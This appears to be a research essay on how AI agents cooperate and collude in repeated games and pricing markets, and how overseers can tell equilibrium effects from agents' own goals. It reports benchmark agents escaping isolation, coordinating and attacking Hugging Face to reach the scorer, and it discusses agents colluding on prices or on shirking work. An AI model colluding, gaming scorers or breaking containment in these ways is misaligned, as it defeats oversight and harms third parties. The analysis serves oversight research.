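Under a team bonus, two coding agents may both prefer careful work but find cursory work safer. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can present a similar choice. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

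Suppose each agent can choose between two plans: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for the rest of the game. Two agents with the cooperative plan get 30 points each, and two that always defect get 10 each. If one agent uses each plan, the defector gets 14 and the other gets 9. With only these two plans available, the game is a stag hunt, and the cooperative plan has the higher expected payoff if there is at least a 6 percent chance that the other player has chosen it too. Cooperation is therefore both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

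The models' behavior varied far more than this calculation suggests. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5 percent of its choices and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5 percent, while people who play a prisoner's dilemma once cooperate about 37 percent of the time. The models were much more alike in coordination games, where their coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. We can't tell from those rates whether the models matched on a safe action or a rewarding one.

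Agents can also plan to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Because the last round is known in advance, backward reasoning rules out cooperation in any round. Gemini 3 Pro applied only part of this logic, cooperating more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten, which isn't an equilibrium choice. Affonso suggests that the model may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but can't rule out that it doesn't apply backward reasoning to these games.

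A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size or generation did, which Affonso attributes to differences in training. But these tendencies changed between releases. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent among Google's Flash models. An organization that upgraded its AI workers might therefore move them to a different equilibrium without changing the bonus or the prompt.

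### Repeated pricing

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when agents differ in patience or information. Copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model set prices in a simulated market where each unit cost $1 to make. With two sellers, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92.

The agents did not know the demand formula. Each round, they read up to 100 rounds of past prices, sales and profits, and their own latest plan, then set a new price. The prompt told patient agents to maximize long-run profit with a discount factor of 0.95, and gave short-sighted agents a discount factor of 0. A run stopped early if prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, and otherwise lasted 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

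| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
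| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The two selling agents kept prices high when both were patient but not when both were short-sighted, as the theory of repeated games would suggest. The theory fits less well when only one was patient, because a single short-sighted seller should have been enough to bring prices down to $1.47, and they stayed above that.

In a typical run of that condition, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one about $1.60. According to the demand formula, the short-sighted agent's best response was about $1.55, but switching to it would have raised its profit by only about 1 percent. An agent that learns from noisy experience could easily overlook such a small gain.

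Unequal information lowered prices further. In a typical run, the less-informed agent held its price at $1.60 while the better-informed agent settled at $1.55, exploiting the fact that its rival could not see the undercutting.

The published figures for three, four and five agents are 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as the number of sellers grows. Lee gives it as $1.33 for four sellers in the same demand system, and the same formula gives about $1.37 for three and $1.31 for five. The table's last column uses these prices instead. Three agents averaged $2.00, the monopoly price for three sellers. Five agents never met the test for stable prices, but even the lowest price among them averaged about 15 percent above the five-seller competitive price at the end. Collusive-looking prices became harder to sustain beyond three agents,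 but less so than the published percentages suggest.

None of this establishes how the agents kept prices high. Keppo and colleagues write that their experiments, by design, do not identify the mechanism. They judge collusion by whether prices converge and how far those prices exceed the competitive level. The agents' written reasoning often mentions avoiding a price war, but the researchers treat this only as suggestive evidence.

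The team repeated some of the experiments with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 57 percent more than the competitive price. They charged almost the same when the prompt told them to avoid collusion. Two short-sighted agents charged 29 percent less than the competitive price, barely above cost. Either one could have more than tripled its profit for the round by raising its price to about $1.33 while the other's stayed the same, so they were far from equilibrium. An overseer who used the competitive equilibrium as the incentive-only prediction would have been wrong about the short-sighted agents too, though this time the prices were below the prediction.

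### Sellers with different models

Keppo and colleagues conclude that diversity among agents tends to break up collusion. Pairing a DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning algorithm, for example, prevented prices from settling and kept them within 8 percent of the competitive level. But when they paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, prices ended up almost as high as with two identical agents, though they took more than twice as long to settle.

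Lee's results cast further doubt on the benefits of diversity. The study used inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with little or no reasoning before each answer. Four agents competed for 200 rounds in markets with one, two or all four models, and Lee ran each combination 20 times.

Four Claude agents captured 79 percent of the extra profit a cartel would earn over competition, four Gemini agents captured 72 percent, and four DeepSeek agents captured 24 percent. Four GPT agents earned less than they would have under competition, usually because their prices drifted above the level a cartel would choose. Every market had four sellers, so a regulator could not have predicted much about these prices from the number of sellers.

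On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the agents earned 73 percent of the cartel's extra profit, compared with an average of 48 percent in the two models' single-model markets. In markets with one agent from each developer, they earned only 2 percent. Most differences between a given mix and its single-model markets are too uncertain to rely on individually, but prices tended to be higher when two of the four agents were Gemini.

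The agents' opening prices may explain this. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Prices usually fell for about 30 rounds and then changed little, so a market that started higher often stayed higher. GPT agents kept adjusting their prices, and two of them were enough to keep most markets from settling.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they varied different things. One made the agents unequal in patience and data, which weakens threats of punishment. The other mixed models from different developers, which may simply start at different prices or stop adjusting at different times.

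Lee also found little sign that agents reliably punished undercutting. After round 30, Gemini agents that had just been undercut lowered their price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude agents only 18 percent. This may be why Gemini agents earned less than their DeepSeek and Claude rivals in shared markets, where Gemini kept the price up and the others made more money by charging slightly less.

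Four of the Gemini markets stayed at the opening price of 3.00. The agents wrongly described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, and by Lee's demand formula, an agent that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 16 times as much in that round. Since a return to competitive prices would have raised every agent's earnings, fear of such a return can't explain why they kept the price at 3.00.

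Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the software around a model can also affect prices. They studied two sellers of identical goods in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the sales. Agents that read the full price history and set a new price every round kept prices high. Other agents read a summary of past results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, chose a set of probabilities for different prices. When these agents faced each other, prices moved toward the competitive level.

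These two arrangements differ in several ways, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most. Still, an overseer who checks only the model and its prompt could miss an important influence on the outcome.

The mixed markets that Bichler and colleagues studied partly resembled Lee's. An agent that read the full history sometimes set a high price, and its rival learned to profit by pricing just below it. But the first agent also occasionally undercut its rival before returning to the high price, so the rival didn't always get the gains.

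Agents can also restrain competition by producing less. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), language models chose how much to produce, and total output determined the price. The models produced less than the equilibrium quantity, and prices sometimes reached twice the equilibrium level according to the paper's main text, or three times according to its abstract. Prices returned to the equilibrium level when the researchers made the few largest firms always choose a best response and left language models running the other firms. The models that had colluded with one another therefore competed when some of their partners wouldn't cooperate.

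### Agents that maximize the joint payoff

Sometimes agents don't play an equilibrium. In one game from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two Gemini agents each chose a quantity *x* and earned *x* × (15 − total quantity). In equilibrium, each chooses 5 and earns 25. Their combined earnings are highest when each chooses 3.75 and earns about 28.1, but either could then earn about 31.6 by switching to 5.625 if the other doesn't change.

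Both agents started at a quantity of 5. One cut to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75. The game had a known last round, so backward reasoning would have kept them at 5 throughout.

The researchers model this behavior by assuming that each agent maximizes its own payoff plus θ times the other agent's, minus a penalty for unequal choices. An agent with θ = 0 and no penalty cares only about itself, and an agent with θ = 1 maximizes the joint payoff. By their estimates, θ rose from 0 to 1 as the two agents came to trust each other. It dropped to 0 when the researchers made one agent increase its quantity, and again in the last round. If θ measured a lasting concern for the other agent, it shouldn't have fallen so far in the last round.

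The prompt also strongly influenced the outcome. In a second game, agents bid for shares of a resource. One prompt included an explanation that everyone would gain if they all bid less, a recommendation to bid low as a signal, and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones. When agents were told only to maximize their payoff in the current round, they moved to the equilibrium. When they were told to maximize their total over several rounds, without further advice, they changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on where they had started.

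In larger groups, the agents cooperated if they could observe each agent's action but behaved erratically if they could observe only the total, even though the total was all they needed to work out their own payoffs. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents care about fairness, which is hard to judge without seeing who did what. Another possible explanation is that the agents were following the prompt's advice, which requires knowing whom to match and whom to punish.

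### From laboratory games to an organization

Experimenters can measure how often agents reach each outcome, but the result applies to a particular model, prompt and set of partners. In Lee's study, DeepSeek agents earned 24 percent of a cartel's extra profit when they faced only one another, and 87 percent when two of the four sellers were Gemini agents.

In some ways, the pricing experiments resemble work in an organization, since the agents interact many times and receive regular feedback on their results. The resemblance is closest when the AI workers' job is to set prices. Keppo and colleagues note that Anthropic has already let Claude do this in a small shop.

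A software team resembles these games less closely. A coding agent makes hundreds of small decisions about what to test and what to leave alone, rather than a single choice between "careful" and "cursory" work, and it may not know how each decision affects its score. It can also message its colleagues and read their code, while the pricing agents could communicate only through their prices. Communication might help agents agree on careful work, but it might help them just as much to agree on slacking.

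Laboratory games may also be too easy for language models to recognize. Their training data includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, and Foster's prompt describes the task as a decision-making study. An agent that can explain a stag hunt might not recognize one in ordinary work, such as reviewing a colleague's code.

Most of the experiments also treat agents as equals, while organizations have managers and reviewers who deal with many others. Qiu arranged 50 agents in a network where a few had far more connections than the rest. Changing the personalities of the best-connected agents, at most a tenth of the group, raised cooperation across the network from 28 to 67 percent. In a team where every coding agent deals with the same project manager, the manager's prompt could influence the equilibrium more than all the other agents' prompts.

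## When an observed equilibrium is evidence of the agents' own goals

When an overseer finds both coding agents doing cursory work at a bonus of 15, how much this reveals about their goals depends on how likely agents following only their scores were to do the same. The payoff table doesn't show that likelihood. The overseer has learned little if such agents would nearly always have slacked together, but a goal of protecting each other becomes a serious possibility if they would nearly always have worked carefully.

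### What the incentives leave open

Economists call a model incomplete if it "makes multiple predictions but does not specify how one is chosen" (Molinari 2020, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*). To complete it, the modeler has to add a selection rule, which gives the probability of each equilibrium when there is more than one.

De Paula uses an example that Boyan Jovanovic published in 1989 to show how much an observer can learn without a selection rule. In a version with AI workers, two agents can each contribute to a shared testing tool. Each agent's loss from contributing is a random amount of utility, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that contributes gains Δ, which is less than 1, but only if the other contributes too. The agents know both losses, while the observer sees only who contributes.

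It is always an equilibrium for neither agent to contribute. It is also an equilibrium for both to contribute if both costs are at most Δ, which happens with probability Δ². Let λ be the probability that the agents both contribute when they could do either. The observer will then see joint contributions in a share *p* of projects, where

*p* = λΔ².

The observer knows *p* but not Δ or λ. If *p* is 0.36, Δ could be 0.6 with agents that always contribute when they can, or 0.9 with agents that contribute 44 percent of the times they can. Because λ can't be more than 1, Δ must be at least the square root of *p*, which is 0.6 here. By watching more projects, the observer could estimate *p* more precisely but still couldn't tell where Δ lies between 0.6 and 1.

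An organization knows more than this observer because it sets the rewards. If it knows that Δ is 0.6, it can calculate λ, but only by assuming that the agents have no other reason to contribute. Suppose that each agent also values working together, by an extra amount *g*. The formula becomes *p* = λ(Δ + *g*)². Agents without this goal that always contribute when they can would then produce a *p* of 0.36, and so would agents with a *g* of 0.2 that contribute 56 percent of the time when they can.

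Incentives can still set limits on how often an outcome should occur. It should occur at least as often as it is the only equilibrium, and at most as often as it is an equilibrium at all. Elie Tamer developed such bounds in 2003 for games such as market entry. Suppose an organization uses the scheme from the two-agent bonus example in many one-off projects, with bonuses spread evenly between 5 and 25. Joint cursory work is the only equilibrium when the bonus is below 10, one of two when it is between 10 and 20, and not an equilibrium above 20. Agents that follow their scores should therefore both do cursory work in 25 to 75 percent of projects, whatever the selection rule. If the overseer finds joint cursory work in 85 percent, then in at least some projects the agents did cursory work when careful work would have earned them more.

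Economists can also avoid needing a selection rule by studying something that is the same in every equilibrium. In one of de Paula's examples, two firms consider entering a market that has room for only one. Exactly one firm enters in every equilibrium where neither firm randomizes, so economists can predict the number of entrants without predicting which firm enters. Similarly, they can predict that the coding agents will do the same kind of work as each other at a bonus of 15, but that doesn't help an overseer learn why the agents chose cursory rather than careful work.

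Matching choices can also look like secret coordination when there is none. Suppose that each agent is careful 90 percent of the time in half of an organization's teams and 10 percent of the time in the other half, and that agents in the same team choose independently. Overall, agents are careful half the time. An overseer who assumes that all the teams are in the same equilibrium will expect two agents in the same team to match 50 percent of the time, but they will match 82 percent of the time. The extra matches come from combining teams that are in different equilibria.

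### How much one observation is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose two agents that aim to protect each other would both do cursory work with probability 0.95. Agents that follow only incentives would both do cursory work with probability *s*, the selection probability of that equilibrium. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/*s*, and the overseer multiplies the prior odds of a protective goal by this ratio.

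The table shows the results for an overseer who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that the agents had such a goal. The last column shows the results if the agents always do the same kind of work.

| Selection probability of joint cursory work | Likelihood ratio if both are cursory | Probability of a protective goal if both are cursory | Probability of a protective goal if both are careful |
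|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 17% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 4.75 | 35% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 68% | 0.6% |

The same logs therefore barely change the overseer's probability of a protective goal in the first row, but raise it above one half in the last row. If the selection probability is above 0.95, joint slacking is slight evidence against a protective goal.

Theories of equilibrium selection give different answers about which row to use. At a bonus of 15, the selection probability is close to 1 under payoff dominance and close to 0 under risk dominance. Experiments can measure how often a model reaches each equilibrium, but if the model has a protective goal, the measured frequency includes the effect of that goal. The overseer needs the frequency for agents without the goal, and may not have any agents that are known to lack it.

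An overseer who thinks that 0.9 and 0.05 are equally likely can average them. This gives a selection probability of 0.475, a likelihood ratio of 2, and an 18 percent probability of a protective goal. The overseer can also report the whole range of probabilities, from 10.5 to 68 percent. This is closer to the approach Molinari describes, in which researchers first work out what follows from the data and the weakest assumptions, then add stronger assumptions and show how each one narrows the answer. An overseer who picks a selection rule just to get a single number hides how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

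The figure of 0.95 also needs justification, because a protective goal may not determine the outcome either. Suppose each agent values the other's score at a fraction θ of its own. With a bonus of 15, it is still an equilibrium for both agents to work carefully if θ is at most two thirds. If θ is 0.2, an agent does best to work carefully when it is at least 61 percent sure that its colleague will too. For an agent that cares only about its own score, the threshold is 33 percent. Mildly protective agents might therefore still work carefully. If they slacked together with probability 0.6, and incentive-followers did so with probability 0.5, seeing both agents slack would raise the probability of a protective goal only from 10 to 12 percent.

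The calculation also compares only two explanations. Joint cursory work would be just as likely if the agents wanted to save compute, wanted the software to fail, or had misread the bonus rule. Evidence against the incentive-only explanation may therefore support any of these as much as it supports a protective goal.

### Twenty teams built from one model

Suppose the overseer checks twenty teams and finds joint cursory work in all of them. If the selection probability is 0.5 and the teams are independent, each finding multiplies the odds of a protective goal by 1.9, and all twenty together multiply them by about 376,000. A 10 percent prior would rise above 99.99 percent.

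But the twenty teams may consist of forty copies of one model, all reading the same prompt. The overseer's 0.5 might then reflect uncertainty about the model rather than chance in each team. When they follow only incentives, copies of this model might always slack together or always work carefully, and the overseer can't tell which in advance. The first team shows how the copies behave, so the other nineteen provide no further evidence. If copies with a protective goal also all behave alike, the likelihood ratio for twenty teams is still 1.9, and the probability of a protective goal is still 17 percent.

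Real copies usually fall between these extremes. Lee's identical DeepSeek agents, for example, kept prices high in only half of their markets. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much the correlation matters. If every pair among *n* observations has correlation ρ, the *n* observations are about as informative about an average as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twenty teams are therefore about as informative as 1.9 independent teams if the correlation is 0.5, and about as informative as 1.1 if it is 0.9.

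Economists often assume that players in similar circumstances will all play the same equilibrium. De Paula considers this reasonable when the players share norms and conventions, for example because they live near each other. Copies of a model have more in common than neighbors do, so the assumption may be even more reasonable for them. But if it holds, all twenty teams together provide only one observation of how an equilibrium is selected.

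A large sample can still show precisely how a model behaves with a given prompt. Foster's 1,440 trials with Gemma 4 leave little doubt that it tends to choose the action listed first, but they are not 1,440 separate pieces of evidence that it had a goal.

Teams built from different models would usually be more informative, though they wouldn't be fully independent, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

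### Explanations that fit almost anything

An explanation can fit many observations just by ruling out very little, so having fitted the most observations is a weak reason for an overseer to prefer it. Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal treat the claim that players will be in equilibrium as a prediction that the outcome belongs to a certain set. They argue that researchers should consider a prediction's precision along with its error rate, because a prediction that names a larger set is easier to get right.

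Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, analyzed a simple way to combine the two. The hit rate *r* is the share of observations that a theory allows, and the area *a* is the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. The theory's score is

*m* = *r* − *a*.

The score ranges from −1 to 1. A theory that allows every outcome has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 1, so it scores 0. According to *Theory as data compression* (2026), Selten derived the measure from several requirements, including that comparisons between theories should depend only on the differences in their hit rates and areas.

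At a bonus of 15, the two coding agents have four possible combinations of actions, and two of these are equilibria in which neither agent randomizes. If the agents always match, the prediction that they will play one of these two equilibria scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The narrower prediction that both will be cursory covers one of the four combinations, an area of 0.25. If both are cursory 60 percent of the time, that prediction scores only 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35.

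Researchers sometimes divide the hit rate by the area instead. This reverses the ranking, because the bolder theory scores 2.4 and the safer one 2. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) uses both versions and notes that subtracting the area is more common and tends to favor theories that account for more of the data. Neither version determines how much precision is worth giving up for a higher hit rate.

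The folk theorem scores badly on this measure. Suppose the bonus is 25, the agents work together with no fixed end, and the overseer has a log of the first ten rounds. There are 4¹⁰ possible logs, or about a million. If the agents' discount factor is at least 0.96, any of them could be the start of an equilibrium. The agents could follow the log for ten rounds and then slack together forever, under the threat that both will be careful forever if either deviates. Even an agent that got nothing in all ten rounds would do better to wait for the later rewards than to deviate. The prediction that the agents are in some equilibrium therefore has a hit rate of 1, an area of 1 and a score of 0.

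A real overseer has only a finite log, but the theory would do better if the overseer could observe average scores over the whole endless game. Only about 36 percent of the feasible pairs of averages give both agents more than the 1.5 that each can guarantee itself. If the observed averages always fell in that region, the theory would score about 0.64.

The claim that the agents have some hidden goal has the same weakness, since almost any log would be consistent with some goal. An overseer has to name a specific goal and work out what behavior it rules out before the logs can support the claim.

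### What a bad outcome shows about the agents

One position is that an equilibrium permitted by the incentives shows nothing about the agents' goals. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the best case for this position, although it is about designing AI systems that can coexist. It points out that the same agents with the same incentives can usually settle into many stable arrangements, some much better than others. The timing of a system's release or the design of its interface may affect which one they reach.

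In one example, competing reservation systems make fake bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and restaurants that are officially full end the evening with empty tables. Each system did what its designers asked, so it would be wrong to infer from the empty tables that the systems wanted to harm diners or restaurants.

AI safety researchers argued about a similar inference in 2021. Andrew Critch had described a future in which AI systems run companies that trade mainly with each other, keep raising production, and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Vanessa Kosoy replied that these systems were not aligned with the goals of their own users or owners. Critch asked whether Kosoy had inferred this from the bad outcome or from a particular decision by one of the systems.

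Paul Christiano also thought the story pointed to misaligned systems, and asked what an aligned chief executive would decide. Critch described an automated executive whose board tells it to consult the board less often, because slower companies are losing business. Each board wants all the companies to slow down, but they fail to reach a deal. Critch saw this mainly as a failure of bargaining between companies. Christiano answered that the systems could do something much better for their owners, knew it, and didn't care. He considered it a central example of misalignment when an executive keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants.

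Much of this disagreement depends on whether any one system could have done better for its owner while the others behaved as before. If none could, the bad outcome may be an equilibrium among loyal agents, so the outcome alone is poor evidence against them. But if a system knew it could have done better, its failure to act is evidence about that system in particular.

When the coding agents are all slacking at a bonus of 15, an agent that switches to careful work alone lowers its own score from 1.5 to 1.25, so their slacking is not evidence that they have stopped pursuing their scores. The switch would give the organization better software, so an agent devoted to the organization would probably switch. Joint slacking is therefore some evidence that the agents put their scores ahead of the organization's interests, but the prompt told them to maximize their scores.

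Joint slacking is evidence of a goal to the extent that agents without the goal would be less likely to slack together. This holds even when the incentives permit joint slacking as an equilibrium, because incentives also permit very unlikely outcomes. A fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, but anyone who saw that happen would start to doubt that the coin was fair.

An overseer may not need to know the selection probability exactly, though it is often poorly known. With a 10 percent prior and the figure of 0.95 from above, a protective goal is more likely than not if the selection probability is below about 0.11. The overseer therefore only has to judge whether incentive-followers would slack together less than about one time in nine.

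### Parallel prices in antitrust law

Courts face a similar problem when competitors charge the same high price. The competitors may have made a deal, or each may have watched the others and expected them to match any price cut. American law against price-fixing requires an agreement, and in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone doesn't prove one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it ruled that a complaint must allege more than parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy.

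Judges therefore look for "plus factors", which are additional evidence such as secret meetings or decisions that would have hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same. The second kind of evidence is weaker when there are only a few sellers, because each may keep its price high in the hope that the others will follow. The European Court of Justice set a similar standard in its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, which held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if coordination is the one plausible explanation. In terms of likelihood ratios, the court wanted the probability of such conduct without coordination to be very low.

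Antitrust courts ask how firms coordinated, and usually take for granted that firms want profit, so the comparison with AI workers is limited. Knowing how AI workers coordinated would not by itself show what they want, because two coding agents could agree to slack purely for the sake of their own scores, and two agents that cared about each other could slack without communicating.

Evidence of an agreement would help convict a cartel, but it might weaken the case that the agents have a protective goal. At a bonus of 15, both coding agents prefer joint slacking, so agents that cared only about their scores would probably settle on it if they could talk. If the overseer finds messages in which they did so, the selection probability for such score-only agents may be close to 1. The messages would prove an agreement, but they would also make the slacking easier to explain without a goal beyond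 the score.

### Is a stable leaning a goal?

Suppose that a model's copies slack together nine times out of ten whenever both kinds of work are equilibria. An overseer who uses 0.9 as the selection probability will conclude that joint slacking is almost no evidence about the copies' goals. A critic could object that a stable leaning toward one equilibrium is itself a goal or a value, and that the overseer has explained away a leaning that comes from the model rather than the payoffs and harms the organization.

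We say that a human worker values quality if they reliably do careful work even when it pays no better than careless work. A developer whose model leaned toward careful work would probably say the same about the model. It would be inconsistent to call a leaning a value only when we approve of it.

But some leanings don't reflect an aim. Gemma 4 presumably wouldn't give up any reward to choose the first action on a list. An agent may also lose no reward by following a leaning that only decides between equilibria. The coding agents get their highest joint score by slacking together, so choosing to slack doesn't show that they would accept a lower score for each other's sake. By the definition used here, an agent has a goal of its own only if it pursues an aim beyond its rewards, so a leaning alone doesn't show that it has one.

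A manager who wants to predict what the same agents will do next week, with the same prompt and bonus, doesn't need to know whether they slack because of a leaning or a goal. The distinction matters more when the agents' circumstances change. An agent that wants to protect its colleague will do careful work if that becomes the best way to help, while one with a habit of cursory work may not.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

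In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. Each had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, examines the agents' actions and reasoning.

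Much of what the agents did fits a simple wish to pass their tests. The benchmark's creators estimate that the kind of break-in the tasks require is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and many hoped to learn from Hugging Face how the scoring worked.

The investigators had AI analysts label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

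| Apparent motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent was supposed to break into | 25 |
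| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose records they read. An agent's stated reasoning doesn't settle what its goals are either, since *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found no consistent relationship between collusive pricing and faithful reasoning in tests of nine models.

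The agents already had answers that would have passed OpenAI's actual scoring rule, but they kept working because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. The extra work could help them pass under the rule they believed in, though days of it would have gained them nothing under the actual rule. An overseer who considered only the actual rule would have misjudged the agents' incentives and might have suspected a hidden goal. A prediction based only on incentives therefore has to start from the rewards that agents believe they face.

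Some of the agents' behavior is harder to explain, even by the rule they believed in. Agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. The others persuaded one of them to end its run while it still had a very large budget left. Agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. A small fraction of agents stayed focused on their own tasks, but Wijk and colleagues did not notice any of these urging others to take on the shared work.

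These sacrifices are weaker evidence of concern for other agents than they would be if the volunteers had given up a good chance of passing. Several of them thought they had already lost that chance, because they had seen an answer in a way they expected the scorer to penalize. The agent with the large budget reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". In that position, an agent that cares only about its score loses nothing by helping. Another agent, which still saw a risk to its own task, abandoned a similar experiment shortly before submitting its answer.

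Training may also explain some of the cooperation. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have treated requests from their peers as instructions. Some recruiters also put considerable pressure on volunteers. These explanations don't rule out concern for other agents, but they make the sacrifices more likely even without it, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

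The number of agents involved adds less evidence than it seems to, because agents that share a model and copy each other are far from independent observations. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. But about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran the same unreleased OpenAI model, and they could read each other's messages. Participation jumped from about 20 percent after one agent reported a breakthrough. Another agent recognized that the attack was outside its task but decided to continue, partly because its peers were doing it.

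The investigation gives good evidence that this model's copies tended to help one another in these conditions, but weaker evidence that they would have accepted a real loss to do so. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behavior or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Answers to those questions might have helped to distinguish a learned habit of cooperation from a goal.

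## Tests that separate equilibrium selection from the agents' own goals

An overseer may be unable to learn the probability that agents will settle on joint slacking when the bonus is 15. But an organization controls its agents' bonuses, colleagues and prompts, so it can change the situation until that probability no longer matters. In the most useful tests, agents that follow only their scores must act one way regardless of what they expect of each other, while agents with a particular goal would do something else.

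### Raising the bonus until one equilibrium is left

When the bonus is above 20, careful work is an agent's best choice whatever its colleague does. Suppose the organization pairs coding agents for a single round at a bonus of 25, doesn't tell either agent who the other is, and keeps their choices out of any log that later agents can read. If pair after pair still slacks, neither the bonus nor any theory of equilibrium selection explains it, because the only equilibrium is for both agents to work carefully.

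The agents might be protecting each other. Suppose each agent values its colleague's score at a fraction *a* of its own. When both slack, each values the outcome at 0.1*b*(1 + *a*). An agent that turns careful alone gets 0.15*b* − 1 and leaves its colleague with nothing. Joint slacking can therefore last if 0.1*b*(1 + *a*) is at least 0.15*b* − 1, which means

*a* ≥ 0.5 − 10/*b*.

For agents to go on slacking, the weight they put on each other's payoffs has to be at least 0.1 at a bonus of 25 and at least 0.25 at a bonus of 40. With a weight of one half, they can go on slacking at any bonus.

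An error in the overseer's payoffs would explain the result equally well. The organization deducts 1 for the compute that careful work uses, but the work may lower the agent's payoff by more than that, perhaps because it leaves less time for other tasks that also count toward its score. If careful work actually lowers the payoff by *c*, joint slacking can last whenever *c* is at least 0.05*b*, which is 1.25 at a bonus of 25 and 2 at a bonus of 40. The test can reject the incentive-only prediction based on the overseer's payoffs, but it can't distinguish between agents having a goal of their own and the overseer getting *c* wrong.

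To separate these two explanations, the organization could pay each agent for its own passes. In Glover's figures, which the two-agent bonus example uses, an agent that switches to careful work while its colleague stays cursory raises its own chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.65 and leaves its colleague's chance at 0.5. With an individual bonus of 8, being careful raises its expected bonus by 1.2. An agent that was slacking to protect its colleague no longer has a reason to, because its care no longer hurts anyone. An agent with a true cost of 1.25 will keep slacking, and so will one that wants the software to fail.

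However, careful work at a bonus of 25 wouldn't rule out that the agents are mildly protective of each other. If each agent values the other's score 0.2 times as much as its own, joint careful work and joint slacking are both equilibria. An agent then does best to slack only if it is more than five-sixths sure that its colleague will slack, so mildly protective agents could easily work carefully and pass this test.

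The colleague should also be a different model, because an agent that expects its colleague to match its choice may slack only to raise its own score. At a bonus of 40, the agent would have to think a match at least 84 percent likely, but two copies of one model might match more often than that.

### What uniqueness costs

An organization may want careful work to be the only equilibrium in daily operation too, as it is for reviewers under the one-way chain of checks. Arranging this usually takes more resources than making careful work one equilibrium among several.

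Under the earlier team bonus, an agent must be paid 6.25 to work carefully next to a careful colleague and 8.33 next to a cursory one. Paying both a little more than 8.33 would rule out joint slacking, but the organization doesn't have to pay both that much.

*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024), a lecture based on a 2004 article of the same name, explains the cheapest scheme when all the agents know one another's bonuses. The organization pays one agent enough to work even if everyone else slacks, a second just enough to work if the first does, a third just enough to work if the first two do, and so on. Here, one agent gets slightly more than 8.33 and the other slightly more than 6.25, although they do identical jobs.

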